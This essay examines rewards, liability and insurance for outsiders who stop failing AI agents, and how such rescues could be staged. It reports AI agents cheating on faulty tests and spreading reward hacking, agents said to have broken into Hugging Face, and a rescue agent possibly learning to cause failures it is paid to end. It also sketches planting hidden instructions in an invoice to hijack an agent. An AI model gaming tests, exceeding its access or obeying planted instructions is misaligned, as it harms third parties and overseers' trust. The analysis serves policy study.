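Like a marine salvor, a whitehat earns a share of what she saves and nothing if she fails. Her reward is much easier to calculate than a salvor's because the blockchain records how much she returned and the currency has a market price, so no tribunal has to weigh ten criteria. She also holds the money, which gives her some of the security that a salvor gets from a lien on the ship. Some protocols let her deduct her reward before returning the rest, but Lido requires her to return everything first.

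The researcher who stops the invoice agent never holds the money she saves the forty firms, so she has nothing to return. To pay her a percentage, someone would have to estimate the amount saved and then collect her share. A percentage would work better if a payment company caught $200,000 on its way to the wrong accounts, because the company would know exactly how much it had saved and could return it to the firms.

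The definition of an emergency would also have to change. The invoice agent will keep doing damage all weekend, so the researcher has plenty of time to study it, and by Security Alliance's rule of thumb she should call an emergency line instead of acting. That would be good advice if an AI emergency line existed and its staff could have the agent stopped. Until then, a better test would be whether the damage is continuing and whether she can reach anyone with authority to stop it.

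Advance consent could solve the payroll problem. The customers who might lose $20,000 have contracts with the operator, so they could agree in its terms of service not to sue someone who makes an emergency stop. The forty firms have no such contract, but they have little reason to sue a person who protected their records. However, the operator would have to adopt these terms before anything went wrong, and a company that leaves its control page without a password probably wouldn't have done so.

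## Would paid rescue make operators less careful?

A cryptocurrency project that promises 10 percent to anyone who rescues its money from thieves has slightly less reason to look for flaws in its own code. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the cost of failure. It is a serious objection to paying people who stop AI agents. But if rescue is cheap and reliable, some precautions cost more than they save, so taking less care can be efficient.

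### What a failure costs the operator

Suppose a company's agent would cause harm *H* of $10 million if it failed and nobody stopped it. An outsider stops it before it does any damage with probability *q*, which is 0.8, and the company then pays her a reward *R* of $0.2 million. If the company has to pay for all the harm whenever rescue fails, its expected cost per failure is

(1 − *q*) × *H* + *q* × *R* = $2 million + $0.16 million = $2.16 million

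If the public paid the reward instead, the company's expected cost would be $2 million, compared with $10 million if there were no rescuers.

The company compares these costs with the price of preventing failures. Suppose overnight monitoring would cut the chance of a failure from 15 percent a year to 5 percent. This reduction is worth $1 million a year to the company if there are no rescuers, $216,000 if the company pays them and $200,000 if the public does. If monitoring costs $500,000 a year, the company will cancel it once it can count on being rescued.

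Suppose each rescue attempt costs $160,000, which a $200,000 reward just covers if four attempts in five succeed. A failure then costs $2.16 million in total, counting everyone's losses. Cancelling the $500,000 monitoring would be efficient, because it would save only $216,000. But when the public pays for rescue, the company avoids $160,000 of the cost of each failure, so it would turn down monitoring that cost $210,000, even though that would be worth buying. Landes and Posner note this drawback of state-funded rewards, but with these numbers it affects only safeguards that cost between $200,000 and $216,000 a year.

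Overconfidence in outsiders could do more damage. If they stop only half of all failures, each failure costs the company $5.1 million on average, and monitoring is worth $510,000 a year. A company that believes they stop 80 percent will cancel the monitoring anyway. For now, 80 percent is very optimistic, since about four-fifths of the AI incidents that Perez counted were not interrupted.

### When the operator escapes some of the harm

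Many operators would not pay for all the harm. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that victims may struggle to show which of several companies caused the harm or that it was foreseeable. In four US states and the District of Columbia, a victim who was even 1 percent at fault recovers nothing. Some operators have too little money to pay, and others are never identified as the agent's operator. The table shows the operator's expected cost per failure in several situations, each with $10 million of harm.

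| Operator | No rescuers | Operator pays the reward | Public pays the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for all the harm | $10 million | $2.16 million | $2 million |
| Has only $1 million | $1 million | $360,000 | $200,000 |
| Victims and rescuers identify it after one failure in four | $2.5 million | $540,000 | $500,000 |
| Has insurance that covers everything at a flat price | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The company with $1 million would be too careless even without rescuers, because it would pay for only a tenth of the harm. If the public pays the reward, this company's expected cost falls by 44 percent, compared with 7 percent for the fully liable company. Charging the reward to operators therefore matters most when they couldn't pay for the harm, and many of them could still pay $200,000.

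Charging the operator also gives the rescuer a reason to identify the operator, which would help the victims too. A public fund could keep that incentive by withholding part of her reward until she handed over any evidence of the operator's identity.

In the late 1980s, Michigan, Illinois and Indiana created public funds to clean up leaks from gas stations' underground fuel tanks. These funds worked much like the flat-price insurance in the table. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* reports that every owner paid the same small fee, whatever the condition of their tanks. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. Leaks then fell by 61 percent in Michigan, from 6.51 to 2.56 a year per 100 sites, and by 46 percent in Illinois, which kept its fund.

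*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) estimated that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 percent, avoiding over 3,000 in eight years. Michigan began with more leaks and slightly older tanks, so some of its larger drop might have happened anyway. The study is good evidence that operators take less care when someone else pays for nearly all the harm, but much weaker evidence that they would do so because of a public reward that would lower a solvent company's costs by 7 percent.

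A 2001 Texas law tried to make small companies bear more of the harm by requiring oil and gas drillers to buy insurance against damage they couldn't afford to pay for. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers then broke water-protection rules noticeably less often, while large drillers' behavior hardly changed. Some small drillers produced less, and those with the worst records closed. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Compulsory insurance for AI agents might likewise work partly by driving small operators out of business.

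### The dispute over naloxone

Researchers have argued for years about whether the overdose antidote naloxone encourages people to take more dangerous drugs. Doleac and Mukherjee (2022), in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, compared US states that widened access to naloxone at different times. They found more opioid-related emergency room visits and thefts afterwards, and no measurable fall in deaths. Their earlier working paper also reported a 14 percent rise in opioid deaths in the Midwest. Critics objected that emergency visits should rise, because people revived with naloxone are supposed to go to hospital. According to Greene, a health care writer, Doleac and Mukherjee redid parts of the analysis and stood by their conclusions.

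Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, found that Doleac and Mukherjee had used wrong dates for the laws and internet search data whose origin could not be verified. After correcting these and other problems, he found no increase in emergency admissions. Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper* adds that hospital data were missing for some quarters in fifteen states.

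Other evidence mostly supports Alexeev's findings. *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023) followed 189 people in Melbourne who injected drugs. After they learned to use naloxone and received a supply, they injected about 9 percent less often, after adjustment for other influences. The margin of error ran from 31 percent less to 20 percent more, so the study rules out a large increase but not a small one. Rees and colleagues linked naloxone laws to fewer deaths and found no rise in recreational use of prescription painkillers. However, *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found that deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids rose after states passed naloxone laws, though states may have passed those laws because their epidemics were getting worse.

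Naloxone therefore doesn't seem to make people much more reckless, but the finding transfers poorly to companies. People who inject opioids risk their own lives, whereas an operator's agent mostly harms strangers. Naloxone can also bring on sudden withdrawal, and in ten interviews for *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, drug users tended to be more cautious when it was available because they feared this. An operator has nothing similar to fear when a stranger stops its agent at public expense. Gas station owners, who weigh the cost of a new tank against that of a leak, are a better comparison.

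### Rewards that make operators avoid rescue

A reward can also be too high. If the fully liable company had to pay $9 million for each successful rescue, a failure would cost it $9.2 million on average. It would then spend up to $920,000 a year on monitoring that is worth only $216,000 to society, or give up a useful agent. *Contractual Holdup* (Shavell, 2007) gives the example of a shipowner who buys a reserve engine to avoid paying an extortionate price for a rescue, even though a rescue is likely.

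No single price gives both sides the right incentives. Faure and Yu cite the economist David Friedman, who argued that a salvor should receive the full value of what it saves, so that it buys every tug worth having. But the shipowner should pay only the cost of the rescue, so that it doesn't avoid worthwhile voyages. Friedman concluded that the price has to be a compromise. Lawmakers could instead charge the operator $200,000 and add a bonus from public money, but a total of $10 million would still be too much, because competing rescuers would overspend on the search.

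An operator that has to pay too much for a rescue may prefer not to be rescued. If it expects to pay *A* when nobody stops its agent, its expected cost per failure is (1 − *q*) × *A* + *q* × *R*, which rises with the chance of rescue whenever *R* is greater than *A*. Suppose victims would trace only one failure in a hundred to the operator, so that *A* is $100,000. If a rescuer always identifies the operator and collects $200,000, the operator has a financial reason to refuse help, remove its name from the agent and hide the stop button.

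Legal protection for AI companies could have the same effect. Haykel describes a 2025 California bill, SB 813, that offered developers a defense against injury and property claims if they passed outside audits. A developer with a strong defense would lose little if a failure went unstopped, so even a modest reward might cost it more than the failure.

Gas station owners had strong reasons not to hide leaks. They risked a fine of $11,000 a day if they failed to report one, and buyers normally test the soil before purchasing a station. The Cato Institute article concludes that owners with private insurance probably didn't hide more leaks than other owners, though it concedes that hard data are lacking. An AI agent's failure may be easier to hide, because it leaves no contaminated soil and the operator may be able to delete the logs. Lawmakers could fine operators that conceal a failure and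 reduce the reward owed by those that report one or ask for help.

### How rewards could distort a rescue

A reward may tempt even an honest rescuer to wait. Suppose the researcher notices the invoice agent when it is about to change the records of one firm, which stands to lose $5,000. If she earns a tenth of the value at risk, stopping the agent immediately would bring her $500. If she waits until it has opened a list of forty firms, she could earn $20,000. A tribunal could remove this temptation by counting the harm the agent would have gone on to do, but that harm is harder to prove the earlier she stops it.

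The agreement that protects cryptocurrency rescuers may create a similar problem, because it applies only when a theft is under way or about to happen. Someone who finds a flaw earlier might earn more by waiting for a thief than by reporting it, unless the project's bug bounty is as large as its rescue reward. Competition makes waiting riskier, since another rescuer may act first.

Paying for time encourages needless work. If a security company receives its expenses plus 30 percent, every extra $1,000 it spends earns it another $300, even if the agent has already stopped. An AI scheme could limit payment to the harm still at stake, similar to the cap on salvage rewards. It could also require the company to justify continuing after spending a set amount.

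Rewards could also lead people to stop healthy systems. Suppose the researcher sees a warehouse company's agent cancelling hundreds of orders, which could be a malfunction or a deliberate change of supplier. If it is a malfunction, stopping the agent prevents $200,000 of harm. Stopping it costs $50,000 either way, including $500 of her own work, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a malfunction is above 25 percent. But if she is paid $20,000 for being right and owes nothing for being wrong, she gains on average whenever that chance is above 2.5 percent.

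Cutting the reward to $2,000 would raise her threshold to 25 percent, but it would also give people less reason to look for failing agents. Charging her $6,000 for each mistaken stop would raise the threshold just as much without reducing the reward. A security company could deposit that sum in advance, but a stranger would probably leave without stopping the agent. Mistakes matter less with the invoice agent, because stopping it costs only $2,500 on average. Stopping it is worthwhile even if the chance of a malfunction is barely above 1 percent.

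### How insurers could charge for carelessness

Private insurance gave Michigan's gas stations a reason to buy better tanks. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, according to the Cato Institute article. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more than a single-walled one but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, after allowing for interest. A past leak raised the premium by 10 to 20 percent.

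An insurer could price coverage for an AI agent in the same way. If it covered both the harm and the reward for the fully liable company, a 15 percent chance of failure would cost it $324,000 a year on average. Overnight monitoring would reduce that to $108,000, so the insurer could offer a discount of up to $216,000. It could also charge less for agents that are easy to stop. If a marked stop button and a phone that someone answers raised the chance of rescue to 90 percent, the insurer's average cost without monitoring would fall to $177,000. The insurer would also have good reason to pay rescuers promptly, since a $200,000 reward could save it from paying a $10 million claim.

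Insurers can easily check a tank's age and construction, but judging an agent's safety is much harder. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, points out that data on agents' failures are scarce and soon out of date, and that most insurers lack the expertise to assess them. Companies with the weakest safeguards are also the most eager to buy cover. Some insurers have therefore tried to exclude AI altogether. By Afroze's account, W.R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, and AIG and Great American followed. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

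An insurance exclusion may make a wealthy operator more careful, because the operator then pays for its own failures. But a company with only $1 million can still leave its victims to bear most of the harm, and neither they nor the rescuer can turn to its insurer for payment. Munich Re, Beazley and Chubb sell specialized AI cover, but Afroze says many organizations can't obtain or afford it.

Most existing policies don't mention AI. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas cites a report that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI risks comes from such "silent" cover. This cover may pay victims, but because insurers haven't priced the risk, a company with a careless agent may pay the same as one with a careful agent, much as gas stations did under Michigan's old fund. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University who advises an insurer, doubts that AI exclusions will become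 as common as exclusions were in the early years of cyber insurance, because AI has so many uses. She expects insurers to rewrite their policies only after a large loss.

Afroze proposes that companies in each industry insure one another, as shipowners do through the P&I clubs. Members would pay less if they followed good safety practices. The pool would compensate victims without requiring proof of fault, then recover the money from negligent members. Membership would be compulsory for companies above a certain size, so that careful companies couldn't stay out and leave careless ones to insure one another. But the small company behind the invoice agent might fall below that threshold, and such operators are the least likely to be able to pay.

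## How could a rescue be staged, and how would it be caught?

A staged rescue is an emergency that someone causes, worsens or invents to earn a reward for ending it. An industry pool or public fund that pays outsiders for stopping AI agents gives dishonest people a reason to stage one.

The researcher in the invoice case could cause the failure herself by sending the agent an invoice with hidden instructions to change bank details, then press the stop button an hour later. If the agent was already failing at one firm, she could give it a list of thirty-nine more firms. She could report a healthy agent and alter its logs to show a failure that never happened. Or she could agree with the operator to let the agent fail, collect the reward and split it. Collusion makes sense only if an insurer or a fund is paying, because otherwise the reward comes out of the operator's own money.

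No one appears to have documented a staged rescue of an AI agent. The closest cases come from ransomware, cryptocurrency, mountain rescue and shipping.

### Causing the emergency

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin worked for companies that help businesses respond to ransomware attacks, and in 2023 they carried out attacks themselves with a third responder, Angelo Martino. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, a criminal group called BlackCat supplied the software in return for 20 percent of any ransom. One victim paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin, which left each of the three men about $320,000 after BlackCat's share. Prosecutors charged Goldberg and Martin in 2025, and both pleaded guilty that December. A judge sentenced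 each to four years in prison the following spring.

They collected a ransom rather than a rescue fee, so they didn't need anyone to believe they were helping. But if a victim had hired one of their employers, they could have been paid a salary to fight their own attack.

Some people have taken cryptocurrency and then presented themselves as rescuers. On August 10, 2021, an unknown hacker took about $600 million from Poly Network, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. According to Vice, the company first pleaded with the thief in a letter that began "Dear Hacker". After the hacker promised to return the money, the company addressed them as "Mr. White Hat" and offered $500,000 and a job as chief security adviser. The hacker returned everything except $33 million that another company had frozen. Fortune's *Crypto platform offers $500,000 bug bounty to hacker for returning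 stolen assets* (2021) reports that the hacker declined the reward, and Vice adds that the hacker later sent it back.

Blockworks' *Poly Network Hacker Returns $600 Million, Offered $500,000 Bug Bounty* describes a debate over whether the hacker had meant well or had found the money too hard to launder. Poly Network had good reason to offer the bounty either way. A victim that wants its money back will call a thief a rescuer if that helps, so its thanks are poor evidence of a genuine rescue.

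Shakeeb Ahmed, a security engineer, tried to negotiate a similar deal. In July 2022 he used false price data to take about $9 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. The IRS's *Former security engineer sentenced to three years in prison* reports that he agreed to return all but $1.5 million if the exchange didn't report him. A genuine rescuer who returned $9 million under Security Alliance's standard terms would have earned only $900,000. Ahmed attacked a second exchange later that month. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. It also ordered him to forfeit about $12.3 million and pay more than $5 million in restitution, according to Investment Executive.

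### Making a real emergency worse

In a separate scheme, Martino sold BlackCat information about five ransomware victims while his employer had him negotiating with the group on their behalf. He revealed their negotiating positions and insurance limits, the US Department of Justice reports, so the attackers knew how much to demand. Holt's *A ransomware negotiator who colluded with attackers to scam victims was sentenced* (2026) reports that officials put the victims' losses at more than $75 million. The US Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* reports that he was sentenced to 70 months in prison and that authorities seized $10 million in assets.

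This kind of fraud is harder to spot because the emergency is real and somebody else started it. An investigator who asked only how BlackCat had broken in would not have suspected Martino. Anyone reviewing a claim for stopping an AI agent would have to check both how the failure began and how it grew after the rescuer arrived.

It can also be hard to tell whether a rescuer made things worse or was only testing. In June 2024 the security company CertiK found that the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken credited deposits before they were complete, so people could withdraw money they had never paid in. CertiK's researchers began with a deposit worth about $116 on June 5 and had withdrawn nearly $3 million by the time the company reported the flaw on June 9. SC Media's *CertiK researchers accused of stealing $3M before reporting crypto bug* gives both sides of the dispute that followed.

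Kraken accused CertiK of extortion, claiming that CertiK wouldn't return the money until Kraken estimated how much the flaw could have cost. CertiK replied that Kraken had threatened CertiK employees and demanded the wrong amount, and that CertiK had made large withdrawals to test whether Kraken would notice. CertiK returned the money, minus some fees. A small withdrawal would probably have proved the flaw, though it wouldn't have tested Kraken's alarms. Whoever was right, a reward based on possible losses gives the finder a reason to demonstrate a large loss and argue for a high estimate.

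### Inventing one

Police in Nepal say that trekking agencies, helicopter companies and hospitals billed insurers for rescuing foreign trekkers who didn't need it. *Nepal charges 32 in fake rescue scam* (Pokharel, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged 32 people in March 2026. *32 charged over fake helicopter rescue scam* (The Star, 2026) reports that the companies allegedly took at least $19.69 million, and that guides pressed people with minor illnesses to fly out. *Nepal probes $6.4m fake rescue racket, seeks prosecution of 33* (Everest Chronicle, 2026) gives a much lower figure of $6.4 million. The case was still in court in April.

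The Star also reports an allegation that guides made some trekkers ill by putting baking soda in their food. But investigators later said they had found no evidence of this so far (Arnette, 2026, *Everest 2026 are Everest climbers being poisoned*). If the rest of the allegations are true, the guides mostly invented emergencies and had little need to cause them.

An insurer abroad would have seen a claim supported by a flight record and a hospital bill. The police allege that everyone who supplied the paperwork took a share of the money. If so, the documents did not independently confirm the claim. An AI fund that accepted one statement each from the rescuer, the operator and the hosting company could be deceived in the same way.

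### Colluding with the owner

The best-documented case involves a salvage company. Shortly before midnight on July 5, 2011, the tanker *Brillante Virtuoso* was drifting near Aden when seven masked and armed men came alongside, said they were "security" and boarded with the master's permission. Less than three hours later, a firebomb they had brought went off in the engine room. Poseidon, a small local salvor, arrived that morning. The fire had almost died out by 10:30, but two hours later it was burning strongly again, and it destroyed the ship. The owner claimed $77 million from its insurers for a vessel whose market value had fallen to $13.5 million.

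In *Brillante Virtuoso* (Teare, 2019), England's High Court found that the ship's owner had arranged a fake pirate attack with help from the master and the chief engineer. Mr. Vergos, the head of Poseidon's salvage team, knew about the plan and was waiting for the call. His team left doors and vents open, which let the fire spread. When the fire was about to go out, he or one of his men broke a valve on a diesel tank to get it going again.

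Teare thought it would have made no sense for Vergos to do this on his own initiative, because salvors earn more when they save more. The salved-value rule therefore gives some protection against sabotage by a salvor acting alone, but an owner with an inflated insurance policy can pay the salvor more to fail than he would earn by succeeding. Payment based on expenses gives less protection, since a salvor can earn it even if the ship burns.

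The insurers won largely because of records that the conspirators didn't control. An audio recorder on the bridge had captured the men calling themselves "security", although several crew members later said the men had called themselves "the authorities". A US Navy ship nearby had logged the crew's first account, and the insurers obtained American documents in 2013 through a freedom-of-information request. A whistleblower's claim of sabotage led experts to re-examine the engine-room photographs, and they noticed the broken valve. Vergos's statement left out the second fire.

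Poseidon's speed also counted against it, because Teare found it improbable that such a small company could have set off within 90 minutes. Courts normally pay salvors more for being prompt, so a quick response can support a larger reward or suggest a fraud. Vergos had also worked for this owner previously, after a fire on another ship. An AI fund could likewise check whether the same rescuer keeps turning up when the same operator's agents fail.

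The owner lost its claim in 2016 after withholding documents. The bank that had lent money against the ship lost its claim in 2019, and Kennedys' *Brillante Virtuoso* confirms that nobody appealed. As of 2025, the owner had not faced prosecution over the fire.

### When does staging pay?

Let *R* be the reward, *c* the cost of staging the rescue, *d* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty, expressed in money, on top of losing the reward. For someone who cares only about money, staging pays on average when

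(1 − *d*) × *R* > *c* + *d* × *F*

Suppose the reward is $500,000, staging a rescue costs $50,000 and investigators catch 30 percent of frauds. Before any penalty, a fraudster can expect to collect $350,000 and spend $50,000, for a gain of $300,000. The penalty must exceed $300,000 / 0.3, or $1 million, to turn that gain into an expected loss. The table shows how quickly the required penalty falls as detection improves.

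| Chance of detection | Penalty at which staging stops paying |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | $4 million |
| 30 percent | $1 million |
| 50 percent | $400,000 |
| 70 percent | About $143,000 |
| 90 percent | $0 |

Many people would consider four years in prison worse than a $1 million fine. But a fraudster in a country that won't extradite may stand to lose only the money a court can reach. If that is $100,000, investigators would have to catch more than 75 percent of frauds to deter such a person. If they could catch only 30 percent, the fund would have to limit the reward to about $114,000.

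Severe penalties also frighten honest people. If the researcher thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a court will wrongly find her guilty and cost her $1 million, her expected loss is $10,000, more than twice what she already stood to lose by pressing the button. Better detection is a safer deterrent, as long as it doesn't come from accusing more people on weak evidence.

### Refusing to pay and taking money back

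Under Article 18 of the Salvage Convention, salvors can lose their payment if they were dishonest or if their fault or neglect made the rescue necessary or more difficult. Someone who invents an emergency has no claim to payment, because salvage requires real danger.

Article 18 is weak because it only takes away the reward. In the example above, *F* would be zero, so the rule would deter fraud only if investigators caught at least 90 percent of it. The rule would have to work alongside criminal law or a fine.

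Tying rewards to verified costs makes staging less profitable. Suppose a security company stages a failure, does $40,000 of work to end it and claims $52,000, its expenses plus 30 percent. With a 30 percent chance of detection, it would receive $36,400 on average, so it would lose money even without a penalty. But if it did only $5,000 of work and faked the remaining hours, it would gain $31,400 on average. The fund would therefore have to verify that the work was done, not just add up the invoices.

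The simplest defense against collusion is to make the operator pay part of the reward. If the operator pays half of the $500,000, the conspirators can take only $250,000 from the fund, and the penalty needed to deter them falls from $1 million to about $417,000. This doesn't work when nobody admits to running the agent. A fund for unclaimed agents would be useful to victims, but it would be the easiest kind to cheat, because a fraudster could release an agent anonymously, stop it under another name and collect the whole reward.

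Logs help most when someone other than the operator and the rescuer holds a copy, but even those logs can record a staged event. The master and owner of the *Brillante Virtuoso* would have known about the recorder on the bridge, and Teare concluded that the supposed pirates were acting when they demanded the safe and asked why the engine had stopped. Someone who knew that a hosting company kept an agent's logs could likewise stage a failure to look accidental.

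Independent reviewers can uncover this, but doing so is expensive. The trial over the tanker lasted 52 days, and the two sides' closing arguments ran to more than 1,400 pages. That might be worthwhile for a $77 million claim, but not for a $1,000 reward. A fund could closely investigate every large claim and a random sample of small ones. It could also require less proof to withhold a reward than a court needs to convict someone of fraud.

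Delaying payment gives evidence time to emerge, but perhaps not enough. It took the tanker's insurers nearly four years, until March 2015, to allege that the owner was behind the fire. Few honest rescuers could wait that long to be paid. The fund could repay their expenses immediately, pay the rest after a few months and reserve the right to reclaim it later (clawback). Clawback only works if the fund knows whom it paid and that person still has the money. Investigators seized $10 million from Martino, less than a seventh of his victims' reported losses.

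### What changes with AI

The plot against the *Brillante Virtuoso* needed at least eleven people, any of whom might have talked. Someone who wanted to make an AI agent fail might need only a misleading web page or invoice that the agent would read. Someone acting alone would have no accomplices who could reveal the plot, and investigators would have to find that one document among thousands.

Someone staging a rescue might need to plant only one misbehaving agent in a team of AI agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, though their instructions forbade it. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one that always cheated. When honest agents gave no warnings, 30 percent of the others were cheating by the fourth round after they first saw its work. In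 a separate experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so an investigator looking for identical copies would have found none.

Someone might therefore be able to disrupt a whole team of agents with one bad example, then offer to stop them. But Vaid studied a single kind of cheating on programming tasks, not failures that harm outsiders. And none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

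Software also makes fraud easy to repeat. Suppose someone stages ten rescues under ten different names, each with the costs and rewards above and an independent 30 percent chance of detection. Without penalties, the expected profit is $3 million. If the fraudster files all ten claims under one name, and the fund cancels them all when it catches one, the chance of keeping any of the rewards is less than 3 percent. The fraudster would then do best to stop at two rescues, for an expected profit of $390,000. Checking claimants' identities could therefore prevent more fraud than examining any single claim more closely.

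### When the claimant is an AI agent

A company could run its own AI agents to find and stop failing AI systems, and claim the rewards. These agents might learn from past claims, including fraudulent ones. Vaid tested something similar by giving agents a shared record of their teammates' work. The share of agents that cheated was 4 percent when the record contained only honest work and 94 percent when it contained a cheat marked as accepted.

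Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating only from 96 to 68 percent. Results varied by model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If rescue agents behaved like the more easily influenced models, a fund would be unwise to let them read the details of a staged rescue, even one it had refused to pay for.

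An AI model might also report a failure of its own. In *Making deals with AIs*, Finlinson and West (2025) offered 14 models a share of $100 for evidence that they were misaligned (roughly, that their goals or behavior conflicted with what people intended). They sampled each model five times and paid for six reports, all from two of Google's Gemini models. The reports mostly described familiar weaknesses, such as making things up. Finlinson and West had promised more for evidence of scheming, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also presented its wish for the bounty as a subtle form of scheming. Claude Sonnet 4 denied being misaligned and pointed out the incentive to fabricate.

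None of this amounts to fraud, and models have changed a lot since May 2025. The experiment is more useful for what it shows about checking claims. Gemini 2.0 Flash had reported that it could produce biased content, so Finlinson and West ran a standard test for stereotypes. The model scored 68, where 50 would mean no bias, which supported its report. But they noted that their labor had cost more than the model's share of the bounty. A fund that receives thousands of small claims from AI agents would face the same problem, and might have to charge a deposit that it refunds if the claim is genuine.

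Penalties are hard to apply to an AI agent, which has no savings to lose and can't go to prison, so only an identifiable person or company should be able to claim a reward. A rescue agent could still learn, without its owner knowing, to cause failures because it is rewarded for ending them. Nobody would have intended a fraud, so prosecutors might have no one to charge. Article 18 handles this better than criminal law does, because a salvor can lose payment through neglect as well as dishonesty. The rule for AI could be stricter and deny a reward to anyone whose own system helped cause the failure, whether or not they knew.

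## How could payment, protection and authority be combined for AI?

Suppose a logistics company's AI agent starts corrupting delivery records at forty other firms on a Friday night, and nobody at the company answers the phone. The firm that hosts the agent spends $120,000 in staff time and equipment tracing it across several servers and shutting them down. This saves $300,000 of the logistics company's own data and software and prevents an estimated $8 million in losses to the forty firms. But one of the servers also ran an unrelated clinic's appointment system, and the clinic loses $90,000 while it is offline. The host would have noticed that the clinic used the server if it had checked its customer list, so assume it was careless but not grossly negligent.

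The stop was clearly worthwhile, saving $8.3 million at a total cost of $210,000, but whether the host gains or loses depends on the rules. The table compares six possible schemes adapted from rules in other fields, since no country appears to have adopted one for AI agents. Under the standing contract, the operator has agreed to pay the host's costs plus 25 percent and to cover claims from the host's other customers.

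| Scheme | Host receives | Who pays the host | Who bears the clinic's $90,000 | Host's final gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity alone | Nothing | Nobody | The clinic, unless the operator was at fault | −$120,000 |
| Cost recovery | $120,000 | The operator | The host | −$90,000 |
| Salvage-style reward, capped at assets saved | Up to $300,000 | The operator | The host | At best +$90,000 |
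| Costs plus 30 to 100 percent | $156,000 to $240,000 | The operator | The host | −$54,000 to +$30,000 |
| 10 percent of averted loss | $800,000 | The operator or the forty firms | The host | +$590,000 |
| Standing contract | $150,000 | The operator or its insurer | The operator, by reimbursing the host | +$30,000 |

With immunity alone, the host would probably act only when a stop cost it little, such as when it could suspend a single account. The immunity would also have to bar claims for breach of contract, because the clinic is the host's own customer. Cost recovery repays the $120,000 but leaves the host liable to the clinic. A host that made a mistake like this in one stop out of three would lose an average of $30,000 per stop.

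The salvage-style reward depends on the value of the operator's own assets. If they were worth only $50,000, the host could not recover even half its costs, although the forty firms would have gained just as much. Even with $300,000 of assets, the host might get much less than the cap. Marine salvors' income has averaged about 8 percent of the value of the property saved, which here would be $24,000. A tribunal that considered the host's expenses would probably award more.

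If the reward were the host's costs plus a percentage, the host would need 75 percent to break even after paying the clinic, and marine arbitrators rarely go above 30. Ten percent of the averted loss would be far more generous, but a small change in the evidence could reduce it sharply. If a tribunal decided that the firms would have noticed the problem early on Monday and lost only $1 million, the reward would fall to $100,000, less than the host had spent. If the operator couldn't pay the full $800,000, each firm would owe an average of $20,000 for avoiding a loss of $200,000.

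The standing contract pays the host, protects it from the clinic's claim and compensates the clinic. A hosting company can use such a contract more easily than a stranger can, because it could add these terms to its existing contract with the operator. But an operator that disliked the terms could move to another host, so a legislature might have to require them of every company that hosts agents.

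Lawmakers could get a similar result without a contract by combining payment of a helper's costs plus 30 percent with the American oil-spill rule, which moves a helper's liability to whoever caused the emergency. The operator would owe the host $156,000 and the clinic $90,000. The total is $54,000 less than the value of the assets the operator kept, so it would gain even if none of the forty firms ever sued it. A tribunal could halve the host's $36,000 bonus because the host failed to check its customer list. The host would still gain $18,000 and would have a reason to check next time.

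### Leaving the decision to the state

Many people would say that only a public authority should order a stop, not a hosting company, however the law divided the costs. An official has no customers to please, can collect reports from several companies, and has to justify the order in court.

Few governments have that power today. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven, of which three apply to a system that is already running. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but no public authority may press it. Vietnamese agencies can suspend a system after a serious incident. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown, but only to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, so corrupted delivery records wouldn't qualify.

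The main American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps.

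The company would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and records of its operation. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill would do little in the logistics case. It applies only to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and only to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. The logistics company would fall far short of that, so the Secretary would have to order the model's provider to suspend the company's account. The agent's program might then switch to another model. Perez points out that the Secretary could not give orders to companies that only supply the computers.

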